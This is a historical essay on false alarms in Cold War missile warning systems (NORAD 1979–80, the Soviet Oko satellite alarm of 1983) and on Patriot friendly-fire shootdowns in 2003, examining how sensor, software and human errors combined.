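# False alarms and mistaken shootdowns in automated missile warning and air defense, 1979 to 2003

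## How missile warning and air defense systems decide, and how they err

Missile warning and air defense systems are networks of sensors, computers and people that detect objects in flight and judge whether they are hostile. A missile warning system looks for nuclear missiles and alerts commanders and heads of government. An air defense system covers a smaller area, usually around troops, ships or an airfield, and can shoot. Both have reported attacks that were not happening. On November 9, 1979, the computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, falsely displayed a mass Soviet missile strike. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported American launches. In July 1988, the US cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot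 missile batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 by friendly fire, which the military calls fratricide.

Four American command posts or a single Soviet satellite control center are too few to estimate a failure rate the way an airline does for engines, by counting breakdowns across thousands of them. But the failures are documented in detail in audits, testimony, recorded ship data and the records of boards of inquiry. The question is what anyone can learn from systems that are installed in very few places and can do great harm with a single error.

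All of these systems followed fixed rules. Engineers decided in advance what a missile's heat or flight path should look like and wrote those criteria into software. None used machine learning, in which a program derives its own criteria from examples, so any lesson for present-day AI must hold despite that difference. The Patriot shootdowns came more than a decade after the Cold War, but the system was developed during it. CSIS, a Washington research institute, dates the concept to 1961, engineering development to 1976 and the first battalion to 1982.

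### Nuclear warning

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) divided the American missile warning system of the time into sensors, computers with their communication links, and command posts, the staffed centers that receive warning data and can order alert measures. The four main command posts were NORAD's, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; that of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate center in Maryland.

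If the Soviet Union had launched missiles, infrared satellites would have detected the heat of the burning motors shortly afterwards, and the system would have compared each heat signature with those of previously observed Soviet missiles. Coastal radars would have detected any submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radars would have detected land-based ones several minutes later.

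The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four command posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analyzed the data and forwarded the result. In a submarine attack, the other three posts could therefore compare data direct from the sensors with NORAD's analysis. Inside Cheyenne Mountain, one set of computers handled all incoming and outgoing messages, while another produced the warnings. The congressional audit *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) identified the message-handling computers as the most critical element because they controlled all communications.

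People entered the chain through three levels of emergency call:

- In a *missile display conference*, duty officers at the four posts evaluated the data together. It ended when NORAD's commander judged that a threat to North America was or was not present. Officers held these calls constantly, most of them routine.
- A *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could direct first steps to help forces survive, such as readying an airborne command post for takeoff.
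- A *missile attack conference* would have included the president. As of October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

All this had to happen in at most about 30 minutes, the time a land-based missile needed to reach the United States. Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning and the BMEWS radars about 15, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive. For missiles from submarines off the coast, an older radar network gave three to seven minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a later account by his colleague Robert Gates.

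The minutes matter most under launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. The National Security Archive (2019) traced the debate over this option through declassified papers. Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that it would deter the Soviet Union by making a strike on American missile fields risky and unattractive. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, chiefly because of false alarms. A White House planning study from around 1960 had already noted that commanders could recall bombers that took off on a false warning but could not recall missiles. The Reagan administration decided not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but kept its policy deliberately vague to leave Soviet planners unsure.

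If commanders waited for BMEWS to confirm the satellite reports, they would have perhaps 15 minutes before impact. A 1975 RAND study estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president decided to launch them. That would leave about eight minutes to check the data, hold the conferences, reach the president and decide. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes was enough for all of this, which may have been true if everyone involved was awake and near a telephone.

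The Soviet Union built a similar chain later and with more trouble. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, described satellites named Oko ("eye") that went on full duty in 1982. From their long elliptical orbits, they could detect a burning missile motor against space but not against the Earth's surface. Ground radars, which worked on a different physical principle, formed a second layer. Podvig argued that the short time available makes assessment and decision almost automatic, leaving little chance of catching a false alarm. But Soviet designers aimed in practice to detect a massive attack and did not require the system to catch isolated launches, which could affect how an officer read a warning of only a few missiles. Postol (2022) estimated that Russian leaders would still get only seven to eight minutes of radar warning of missiles from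 submarines.

### Air defense

Patriot goes through the same stages faster and ends by launching missiles. The U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes the sequence. A radar searches a set volume of sky. When it detects an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. Air defense systems give each track a number, which operators use to ask about it. The system then identifies the object as hostile, unknown or one of several grades of friend, ranks the targets, launches missiles and guides them to intercept. Two operators, one of them an officer, watch this on consoles in a truck-mounted shelter, the only part of the battery that is staffed during a battle.

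Identification relies partly on IFF (identification friend or foe). The battery sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists five modes, including an unencrypted Mode 1 and an encrypted Mode 4. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft also won't answer if its transponder has failed or the battery has not loaded the right codes. Patriot's software nevertheless treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

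The next step is permission to fire. Patriot units work under Air Force control, but in March 2003 the rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defense, for instance at an anti-radiation missile homing in on its radar. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) argues that against ballistic missiles the steps happen too fast for people to take a direct part in them. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He warned the Army about its use of automation well before 2003, so he is a party to the dispute.

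Patriot operators can engage a target in two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. If the operator is confused, distracted or slow, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches a missile in automatic mode. Automatic mode is a form of supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process and a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. People may not be able to do that job because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence.

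An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A high level of automation made sense there, in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many ambiguous objects, and Hawley called its algorithms "brittle" in those conditions, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual situations. By Hawley's account, early guidance to crews was to leave the automatic mode alone. The 1987 manual left the choice to each unit's standing procedures.

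### False alarms, misses and the second sensor

A false alarm is a warning or hostile classification when no attack is under way. A miss is an attack that the system fails to report. Designers can reduce either error by accepting more of the other, but they cannot eliminate both.

The reason is that harmless things resemble missiles. Hart and Goldwater noted that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give infrared readings similar to a rocket's. Imagine that the software scores every flash by how closely it matches a missile plume, and reports whatever scores above some threshold. Faint or unfamiliar missiles will score low, and some sun glare will score high. Lowering the threshold catches more of the faint missiles and lets in more of the glare; raising it does the reverse. Only a better sensor, or a further source of information, reduces both errors at once. (How many alarms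 turn out to be real depends also on the base rate, which is how often real attacks occur among all the events a system examines.)

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US military instruction under which the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but never reduced to zero. Under the instruction, commanders in a war zone accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because short-range missiles arrive quickly, while warning of nuclear attack on North America leaves little room for error. Accepting more false reports seems reasonable when an alarm only sends soldiers to take cover, but less so when it can also launch a missile at whatever set it off.

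The main protection against false alarms in nuclear warning is two-sensor confirmation, officially called "dual phenomenology." An attack should show on two physically different sensors, usually infrared satellites and ground radar. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand, and the two err independently. Both will then raise a false alarm in the same hour only once in a million hours (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But a strict rule that both must agree also misses more real launches. If each sensor misses 5 percent of them, the rule will miss almost 10 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). These numbers are illustrative, but the tradeoff is general. Waiting for the second sensor also uses up minutes.

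Two-source confirmation depends on the sources being independent. Sun glare can fool an infrared satellite but doesn't affect radar, so the rule works well against errors of that kind. It offers much less protection against a fault in a computer that handles the data from both. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes two-source confirmation as current American practice. It also cites a Pentagon assessment of December 2025 that China now has the radars and satellites to launch a counterstrike before incoming warheads explode, so a third country now faces the same problem.

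### Where errors enter

An error can enter this chain at the sensor, in the software that classifies what the sensor detects, in the display or message that carries the result, or in a person's reading of it.

Sensor errors have physical causes. In October 1960 a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which produced a report of a missile attack that officers soon recognized as false. Classification errors can occur even when the measurements are correct. The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait, and its flight path met the Patriot computer's programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. As with other thresholds, narrower criteria would have spared the Tornado at some risk of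 missing an unfamiliar weapon.

A faulty chip caused NORAD's false alarms of June 1980. NORAD continually sent the other command posts a test message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The sensors had detected nothing. Requiring two sensors to confirm an attack could not have prevented the bad message, but officers could check it against the direct sensor feeds. The sensors were not at fault in November 1979 either, when data simulating an attack reached the live warning display.

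People can also misread a system that is working as designed. Before the F-18 shootdown, Patriot batteries were keeping their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. An officer at battalion level then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thought the officer either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. People also catch many false alarms. In June 1980, officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

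Deciding where an error occurred takes some judgment. Investigators traced the Soviet alarm of 1983 to software that mishandled reflected sunlight, but one could as easily blame a sensor that let the sunlight in. Fatal accidents tend to involve errors in several places. The F-18 order was fatal only because radar interference had already created a false ballistic missile track. In the Tornado's case, the aircraft's transponder gave no reply, the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes that might have offered a second chance to identify it, the software classified the descending aircraft as a missile, and the crew, whom the Army had trained to trust the system, fired.

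## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in the government record

### November 9, 1979

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown wrote the main official account of the 1979 alarm in a memorandum to President Carter. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, forwarded it twelve days after the alarm and remarked in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that it added very little to what Brzezinski had already told the president. Brown was defending a system that his own department ran. He gave the order of events and several intervals, but no clock times.

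The alarm began when a test attack scenario, simulated data for a Soviet strike, entered the live warning display in Cheyenne Mountain. NORAD's computers automatically passed such warnings to other command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, and 1,400 missiles in all, according to a later National Security Archive posting. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. They began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid, and the deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference.

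In less than 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), who had direct sensor feeds to compare, noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. Inconsistencies emerged at NORAD after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches to match the display and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the officers on the conference call judged the threat spurious. Nobody convened the missile attack conference that would have brought in President Carter.

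By then aircraft were already taking off. Ten fighters went up, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, with neither the president nor the defense secretary aboard. But Brown assured Carter in his memorandum that the military had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and had ordered no higher alert for any nuclear force. Kimball (2019) wrote in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert that day. Brown's memorandum contradicts this, and Kimball may have confused the incident with June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

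The headline of the Archive's later posting conflicts with Brown on another point. It states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. NORAD's own briefers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that almost from the outset they had thought the warning very probably false, so the headline may have left out the word "no" by mistake.

The scenario was hard to dismiss on sight because its content made sense. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, described the display as the unmistakable picture of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, as one would expect from data written to test a warning system. Officers who looked only at NORAD's display would have had little reason to doubt it, so they needed to check the sensor data.

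### The training tape

Based on Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the computer by mistake. This is still the popular version, but NORAD's investigators could not confirm it.

NORAD set up an operations review board that worked much like an aircraft accident board. After four months of tests, the last on February 14, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), sent the result to the Air Force chief of staff. The board could not reproduce exactly how a machine called the Message Generator Recorder had failed on November 9, and Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

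In every official account, simulated attack data reached the live system. A tape may well have been involved, since the State Department told NATO allies that the cause was the mistaken transmission of part of a test tape, not operator error. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion and says that NORAD was running software that simulated an attack to test its new computers, and that the simulation reached the regular display for reasons nobody could explain. The record therefore does not establish that an operator picked up the wrong tape, but some other human mistake remains possible.

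Testing took place on the live system because NORAD's request for a separate test computer had failed for lack of money. After the alarm, Brown told Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated," because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating and warning everyone first.

On two consecutive days in March 1980, test data reached NORAD as real. On March 5, engineers were testing a new PAVE PAWS radar on the West Coast that was not yet in service. Two simulations went as planned. In a third, the radar's computer misidentified one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, which convened a missile display conference about a minute after the simulation began. The next day, during a satellite test, a switch at a ground station in Australia was set to the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real. Everyone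 involved had known about the test for 72 hours.

According to memoranda written the day after and collected in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), officers recognized both errors quickly and no forces reacted. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the March 6 error on the operator in Australia, while William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, blamed an operator at Buckley, the American control station, for giving a wrong order. Brown's rule had dealt with one route by which simulated data could enter the system, but the data in these errors entered through two others.

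### May 28 and June 3, 1980

The next series of false alarms had a different cause. On May 28, SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the alternate command center in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. The displays at NORAD and the Pentagon showed none. Nobody took alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The public did not know about this first alarm until the Archive published a reference to it in 2012.

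The second false alarm came in the early hours of June 3 and lasted about half an hour. The first false attack appeared at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time. The table combines Hart and Goldwater's account with two internal ones, Brown's report to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) and Budura's chronology for NORAD (in *3/6 June False Indications*, 1980). It aligns their different clocks as *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) does in its reconstruction from the declassified papers.

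| Minutes from first display | False display | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | SAC: 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 within seconds | |
| 2 | | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start engines |
| 3 | | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| about 4 | SAC's display clears | SAC orders engines off, crews to stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles from submarines | |
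| 14 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles, all shown as having already hit | Pentagon duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | | Duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 32 | | Conference ends |
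| 33 | | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater add that SAC telephoned NORAD just after the first display and heard that NORAD had no sign of any launch. No other account mentions this call. If it took place, SAC crews started their engines anyway, because the rules required the duty officer to alert them on any indication of attack. Brown (1980) explained the reason for this to Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 it kept them on the ground and relied on warning to get them off in time, so crews had to respond even to a warning that was probably false.

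Brown wrote that the right people recognized the false indication within two or three minutes. Hart and Goldwater, whose staff talked to Air Force personnel, list three signs that it was false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. The Pentagon's display, for instance, showed that 220 missiles had already landed. SAC had slightly less information for checking the 2,020 land-based missiles on its display than for checking the 200 from submarines. It could check the land-based missiles against satellite data, but the BMEWS radars that were the supposed source reported only to NORAD.

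It is harder to see why the alarm then went on for another half hour, and especially why the Pentagon duty officer raised the level of the call after NORAD had already assessed the information as false. Hart and Goldwater say he did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls this explanation "way too generous," since nobody has explained why he could not have ended the alarm much earlier. Whatever he intended, Brown told Carter that Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because a threat assessment conference had convened. The plane stayed up for several hours.

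The president's airborne command post also nearly took off. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later describes it moving into position for takeoff near Washington. By then the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's display, and the senior watch officer told its crew to hold.

Carter had asked about false alarms before, in connection with his 1978 visit to the Pentagon's command center, and Brzezinski (1978) summarized Brown's answers to his questions in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*. This time Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had triggered the display. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski could answer only the first question. The systems were connected, but the connection had apparently not made them behave in the same way.

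### June 6

To find the fault, NORAD restored its computers to their June 3 configuration and ran them, hoping the error would recur. It also installed a "software trap" to catch the error. On the afternoon of June 6 the error recurred, and the trap did not stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. A few seconds later the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the alternate center's showed 2,020.

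Two minutes in, SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon opened a missile display conference. NORAD formally reported no attack a minute and a half later, and the conference ended at minute four. The false numbers kept appearing until about minute 14, and SAC ended its alert at minute 17. The 2023 reconstruction raises the reasonable questions of why SAC sent its crews out at all, when everyone had learned three days earlier that the system was producing false messages, and why it took 13 minutes after the conference ended to stand down.

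GAO's 1981 audit lists a threat assessment conference for June 6, which seems to be a mistake. According to a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the alarm did not reach that level, and NORAD's and Brown's accounts agree.

### How zeros became missiles

The false numbers came from a communications multiplexer, a small computer that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD also used it to send constant test messages in the same format as a report of an actual attack. When the lines were working, the other posts continuously received reports of an attack by zero missiles.

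The faulty circuit began replacing 0s with 2s, so a field that should have read 000 could read 002 or 200. The 2s appeared at random, in different fields and at different command posts, so the displays disagreed. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one unreliable bit could produce this error.

NORAD's test messages used the same format as attack warnings, so a corrupted test message looked like a valid report of an attack. The same fault would have been harmless in a message with no field for missiles, which would have arrived garbled and led someone to call a technician. GAO attributed the failure to insufficient software checks on outgoing warning messages, because nothing compared what the multiplexer sent with what the main computer had given it.

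NORAD also could not see the false warnings it was sending SAC. Its own display, which received data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, stayed correct through all three alarms. In November 1979, by contrast, NORAD's own display had been wrong. In June 1980, NORAD's officers could truthfully tell SAC that they saw no attack, but the two groups had to work out by telephone that they were looking at different data.

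The evidence that the multiplexer was at fault is stronger than the evidence that the 46-cent chip made famous by newspapers was. In mid-June, a Pentagon task force thought a single integrated circuit was the most likely cause but was not certain. On July 12, Brown reported that the suspect circuit had not failed again in NORAD's tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside this. In October, Hart and Goldwater reported it as settled that the chip was at fault, and said that NORAD had reproduced the error on June 6.

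These statements are compatible. On June 6 the whole system failed again while running in its earlier configuration. Brown was writing about later tests of one suspected circuit, and an intermittent fault may not recur during testing. Texas Instruments, the Air Force Academy's chemists and a commercial laboratory in Boulder examined tarnish on the chip and its pins, and all concluded that it had not caused the failure. Ford Aerospace, a NORAD contractor, agreed about the tarnish but still named the chip as the cause. Investigators had good reason to blame the multiplexer, since all three alarms happened with the same equipment in use and none reached the one display that bypassed the multiplexer. The chip inside it was the probable cause, but no explanation of why it failed was published. According to the 2023 reconstruction, stray 2s also do not account for the 9,000 missiles of May 28 or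 the 6 of June 6.

### Brzezinski's night call

Robert Gates told the best-known story about these alarms in his memoir. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which would date the call to November 1979, the date the Archive gave in 2012.

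The details fit June 3, 1980 much better. That alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington. Its displays showed 200 missiles and then 2,020 more, for a total of 2,220, compared with 1,400 in November. It lasted over half an hour, long enough for three telephone calls, while the November alarm was over in six minutes. SAC's crews started their engines in June, but according to Brown, the nuclear forces did nothing in November. The National Security Archive's later posting quotes Odom on the June 3 conference call: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie."

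In March 2020, Kimball changed the date of the call in his essay to June 3, citing newly declassified documents from the Archive. The version Global Issues reprinted as *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) still dates the call to November. Even Kimball's corrected text attributes the June call to software simulating an attack, which was the cause of the November false alarm.

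*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes another night call to Odom, at 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, after a single West Coast radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. The rules required the duty officer to bring Brzezinski and Brown into the call. He considered it but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "very chilling" to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left. The alarm involved only one missile, so it cannot be the source of Gates's story, but it shows how a warning could reach Odom, Brzezinski's assistant, at night without going any higher.

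The case for June is circumstantial, and only the tapes are evidence against it. But if officers recognized the June alarm as false within two or three minutes, as Brown said, it is odd that Odom was still passing on a count of 2,200, which no display could have suggested before the sixth minute. Either the story was embellished in retelling, or the White House was slow to learn what the command posts knew.

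### The computers and the corrections

NORAD began a program called 427M in 1968 to replace the computers in Cheyenne Mountain. By 1981 the program consisted of 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. GAO found that the system would reach initial operation in November 1981, five years late, and the Air Force's inspector general put the cost overrun at $80 to $100 million. NORAD was already using the system to process live warnings before it reached initial operation.

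GAO blamed two decisions. The first split management of the program among eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The second, in 1970, required NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, though NORAD had protested their use in at least one part of the system. Those computers were not built to process data as it arrived, and adapting their software took nearly a quarter of NORAD's software resources. NORAD had to put off 49 requirements of the missile warning system because it lacked computer capacity.

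Hart and Goldwater thought the government's purchasing rules were partly to blame. NORAD had to buy warning computers under the same procedures as payroll computers, and they wanted an exemption. GAO disagreed, and its figures are persuasive. Buying the equipment took 34 months, which was normal, but getting it to work was expected to take another 121 months, compared with a typical 30.

GAO traced the false alarms to procedural errors and poor software checks, so none of this directly explains them. It is connected, though, because NORAD had no separate test facility and had to test a system still under development while using it for missile warning. After November 1979, NORAD received the money for a duplicate system outside the mountain, which it leased and bought for $16 million. The duplicate began limited operation in September 1980.

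The other main corrections followed from the faults in the message design:

- NORAD changed its line test to an ordinary communications message with no missile counts.
- It installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounds whenever a real warning message goes out. Its commander now had to release every such message.
- Programmers added software to trace each message through its preparation, along with a cyclic redundancy check. In this method the sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and the receiver calculates it again, so that a mismatch reveals a change on the way.
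- SAC's duty officer now had, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.
- The command posts kept a telephone line open at all times, so that people could quickly overrule a false display.

NORAD also switched to its backup computer, which had different hardware and software, until it could verify the repairs. The new SAC rule was the most delicate change because it gave up some of the head start the old rule had provided. Hart and Goldwater defended the old practice of sending crews out early. They also asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come before it. Brown similarly feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

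Brown was much more worried in private than in public. On June 7 he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and that his confidence in the computers had weakened further. He promised to be "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs with as little publicity as possible. A week later he suggested answers for the press, including that there was no chance of any irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom called for an outside commission instead of leaving the review to Brown or the military, partly to satisfy critics of the administration. Hart and Goldwater's investigation and GAO's audit came closest to such a commission, though both relied heavily on what NORAD and the Air Force told them.

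The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report to Brown dated June 14, describes a conference call held to make sure every command understood the new warning procedures. The version released in January 2025 still withholds what the commands heard on that call.

### Brezhnev's protest

The Soviet leadership had read about the November alarm in the press and may also have detected the American response, though the evidence is unclear. On November 13, 1979, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message from Leonid Brezhnev. Vance (1979) gives the full text. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger." He was especially troubled by reports that neither Carter nor Brown had heard of it at the time, because this meant the world could come to the brink of war without American leaders knowing. He wrote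 that such errors had to be excluded completely, "not 99, but all 100 per cent."

The Pentagon drafted the reply, which rejected Brezhnev's statements as "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought this gratuitously insulting. In a memo that may never have reached Vance, he wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. He proposed milder language, but Vance had already accidentally approved the harsher version, and a mid-level official delivered it on December 4. Later that month, the Soviets answered that they had not been looking for a polemic and that their concern was natural.

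According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, the State Department was wrong when it told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. U.S. assurances about control of the nuclear forces were better founded, but they did not fully answer Brezhnev, because fighters and a presidential command plane had taken off in response to a simulation and Soviet officers watching them could not have known that.

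Dobrynin raised the subject again in June 1980, and Carter's new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, told him that human judgment kept false signals from creating any danger of war. State Department historians later wrote that the alarms had strengthened fears in the White House of an accidental nuclear war. In June, journalists also asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

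## The Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983: testimony and physical reconstruction

The Soviet warning satellites were still experimental in June 1980, when that official hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one. The Soviet military accepted them for service nine months before the night of September 26, 1983, when the system's computer reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In the popular version of the story, he prevented a nuclear war.

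### The evidence

Memoranda, chronologies and an audit document the American alarms. The sources on the Soviet alarm are interviews that Petrov gave years later, a few memoirs and semi-official histories, and technical analysis by outsiders. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent." A high-level commission investigated the alarm for the defense minister, but nobody has published its report.

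The public first heard of the alarm in the 1990s, from the memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, the general who commanded the Soviet missile and space defense troops from 1967 to 1986. He is also the source for the commission's conclusions. He kept no diaries, according to Pozdeyev (2019) in *Zona otvetstvennosti* ("Zone of Responsibility"), a Russian centenary volume about him, so he was probably writing from memory ten years later.

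The fullest account of the night is in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a book by the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov. Podvig helped Hoffman with some of the materials and sees no reason to doubt what Petrov said. Still, nearly everything known about what happened in the control room comes from Petrov.

The date of the false alarm is not entirely certain. One semi-official Russian history puts it in July 1983, though Podvig suggests in a 2022 essay for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project that this may be an error. The date matters because the usual physical explanation depends on the sun's position near the autumn equinox.

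### How the Oko satellites looked for missiles

Because the Oko satellites could not pick out a missile against the Earth, they had to view the American missile fields almost edge-on. According to Podvig's 2002 history of the system, each satellite circled the Earth twice a day on a long, steeply inclined orbit, coming within about 600 km of the surface and climbing to about 39,700 km. (Another published figure for the maximum altitude is 32,000 km, but that orbit would take less than twelve hours.) A satellite could see a missile's exhaust against space when the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's motor burned out.

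Each satellite was in that position for about six hours a day, so a continuous watch needed at least four. The full design had nine, and seven were working in September 1983.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explained in *False alarm, nuclear danger* how this grazing view kept false alarms down. Against black space, little else could be mistaken for a missile. They also believe that the detectors used narrow infrared bands, at 2.7 or 4.3 micrometers. Hot water vapor and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust shine brightly in those bands, while the same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb light at those wavelengths. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud crosses a long stretch of this absorbing air to reach a satellite near the horizon, so it arrives much weaker.

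The air also hides missiles at low altitude, so a satellite cannot detect the exhaust at 2.7 micrometers until the missile has climbed 10 to 15 km, or at 4.3 micrometers until it has climbed 30 to 40 km. The designers gave up detecting missiles in the first minute or so of flight in exchange for fewer false alarms.

The satellites sent essentially all their data to the ground for processing at Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 km southwest of Moscow. A computer there determined whether a signal was a launch, and Podvig writes that the system's designers were particularly proud of leaving this to computers. The operators could also look at pictures, probably from smaller telescopes on the satellites.

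### The sunlight explanation

Forden and colleagues identified the satellite on watch as Cosmos 1382, which was reaching the top of its orbit above northern Europe shortly after midnight in Moscow. From there, the main American missile field, around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, lay near the edge of the Earth. By their account, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom and into space would have met the sun at the moment the alarm sounded.

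With the sun on the far side of the missile field, clouds above Malmstrom could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. High clouds lie above most of the air that absorbs light, so their reflections would have lost little strength. Clouds usually scatter light in every direction, but near the equinox the angles allowed specular reflection, in which a cloud acts as a mirror and sends many times more light in one direction. The satellite's grazing view normally suppressed reflected sunlight, but in this case it would have brought that light straight into the detector. The computer would have counted another launch each time a new cloud reflected the sun.

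The three authors present this as a guess. They could calculate the positions of the sun and the satellite, but they did not establish that there were high clouds over Montana that day. The official finding broadly supports their explanation. According to Votintsev's memoirs, the commission concluded that the software had wrongly processed the signal in difficult lighting conditions. Podvig's account of this finding does not mention clouds or Malmstrom.

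Another reason for caution is that Cosmos 1382 had been in orbit since June 1982 and had already passed through one autumn equinox without any publicly known alarm. Perhaps no high cloud was in the right place that year. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that September 1983 may have been the first time the rare alignment occurred since the system went into operation.

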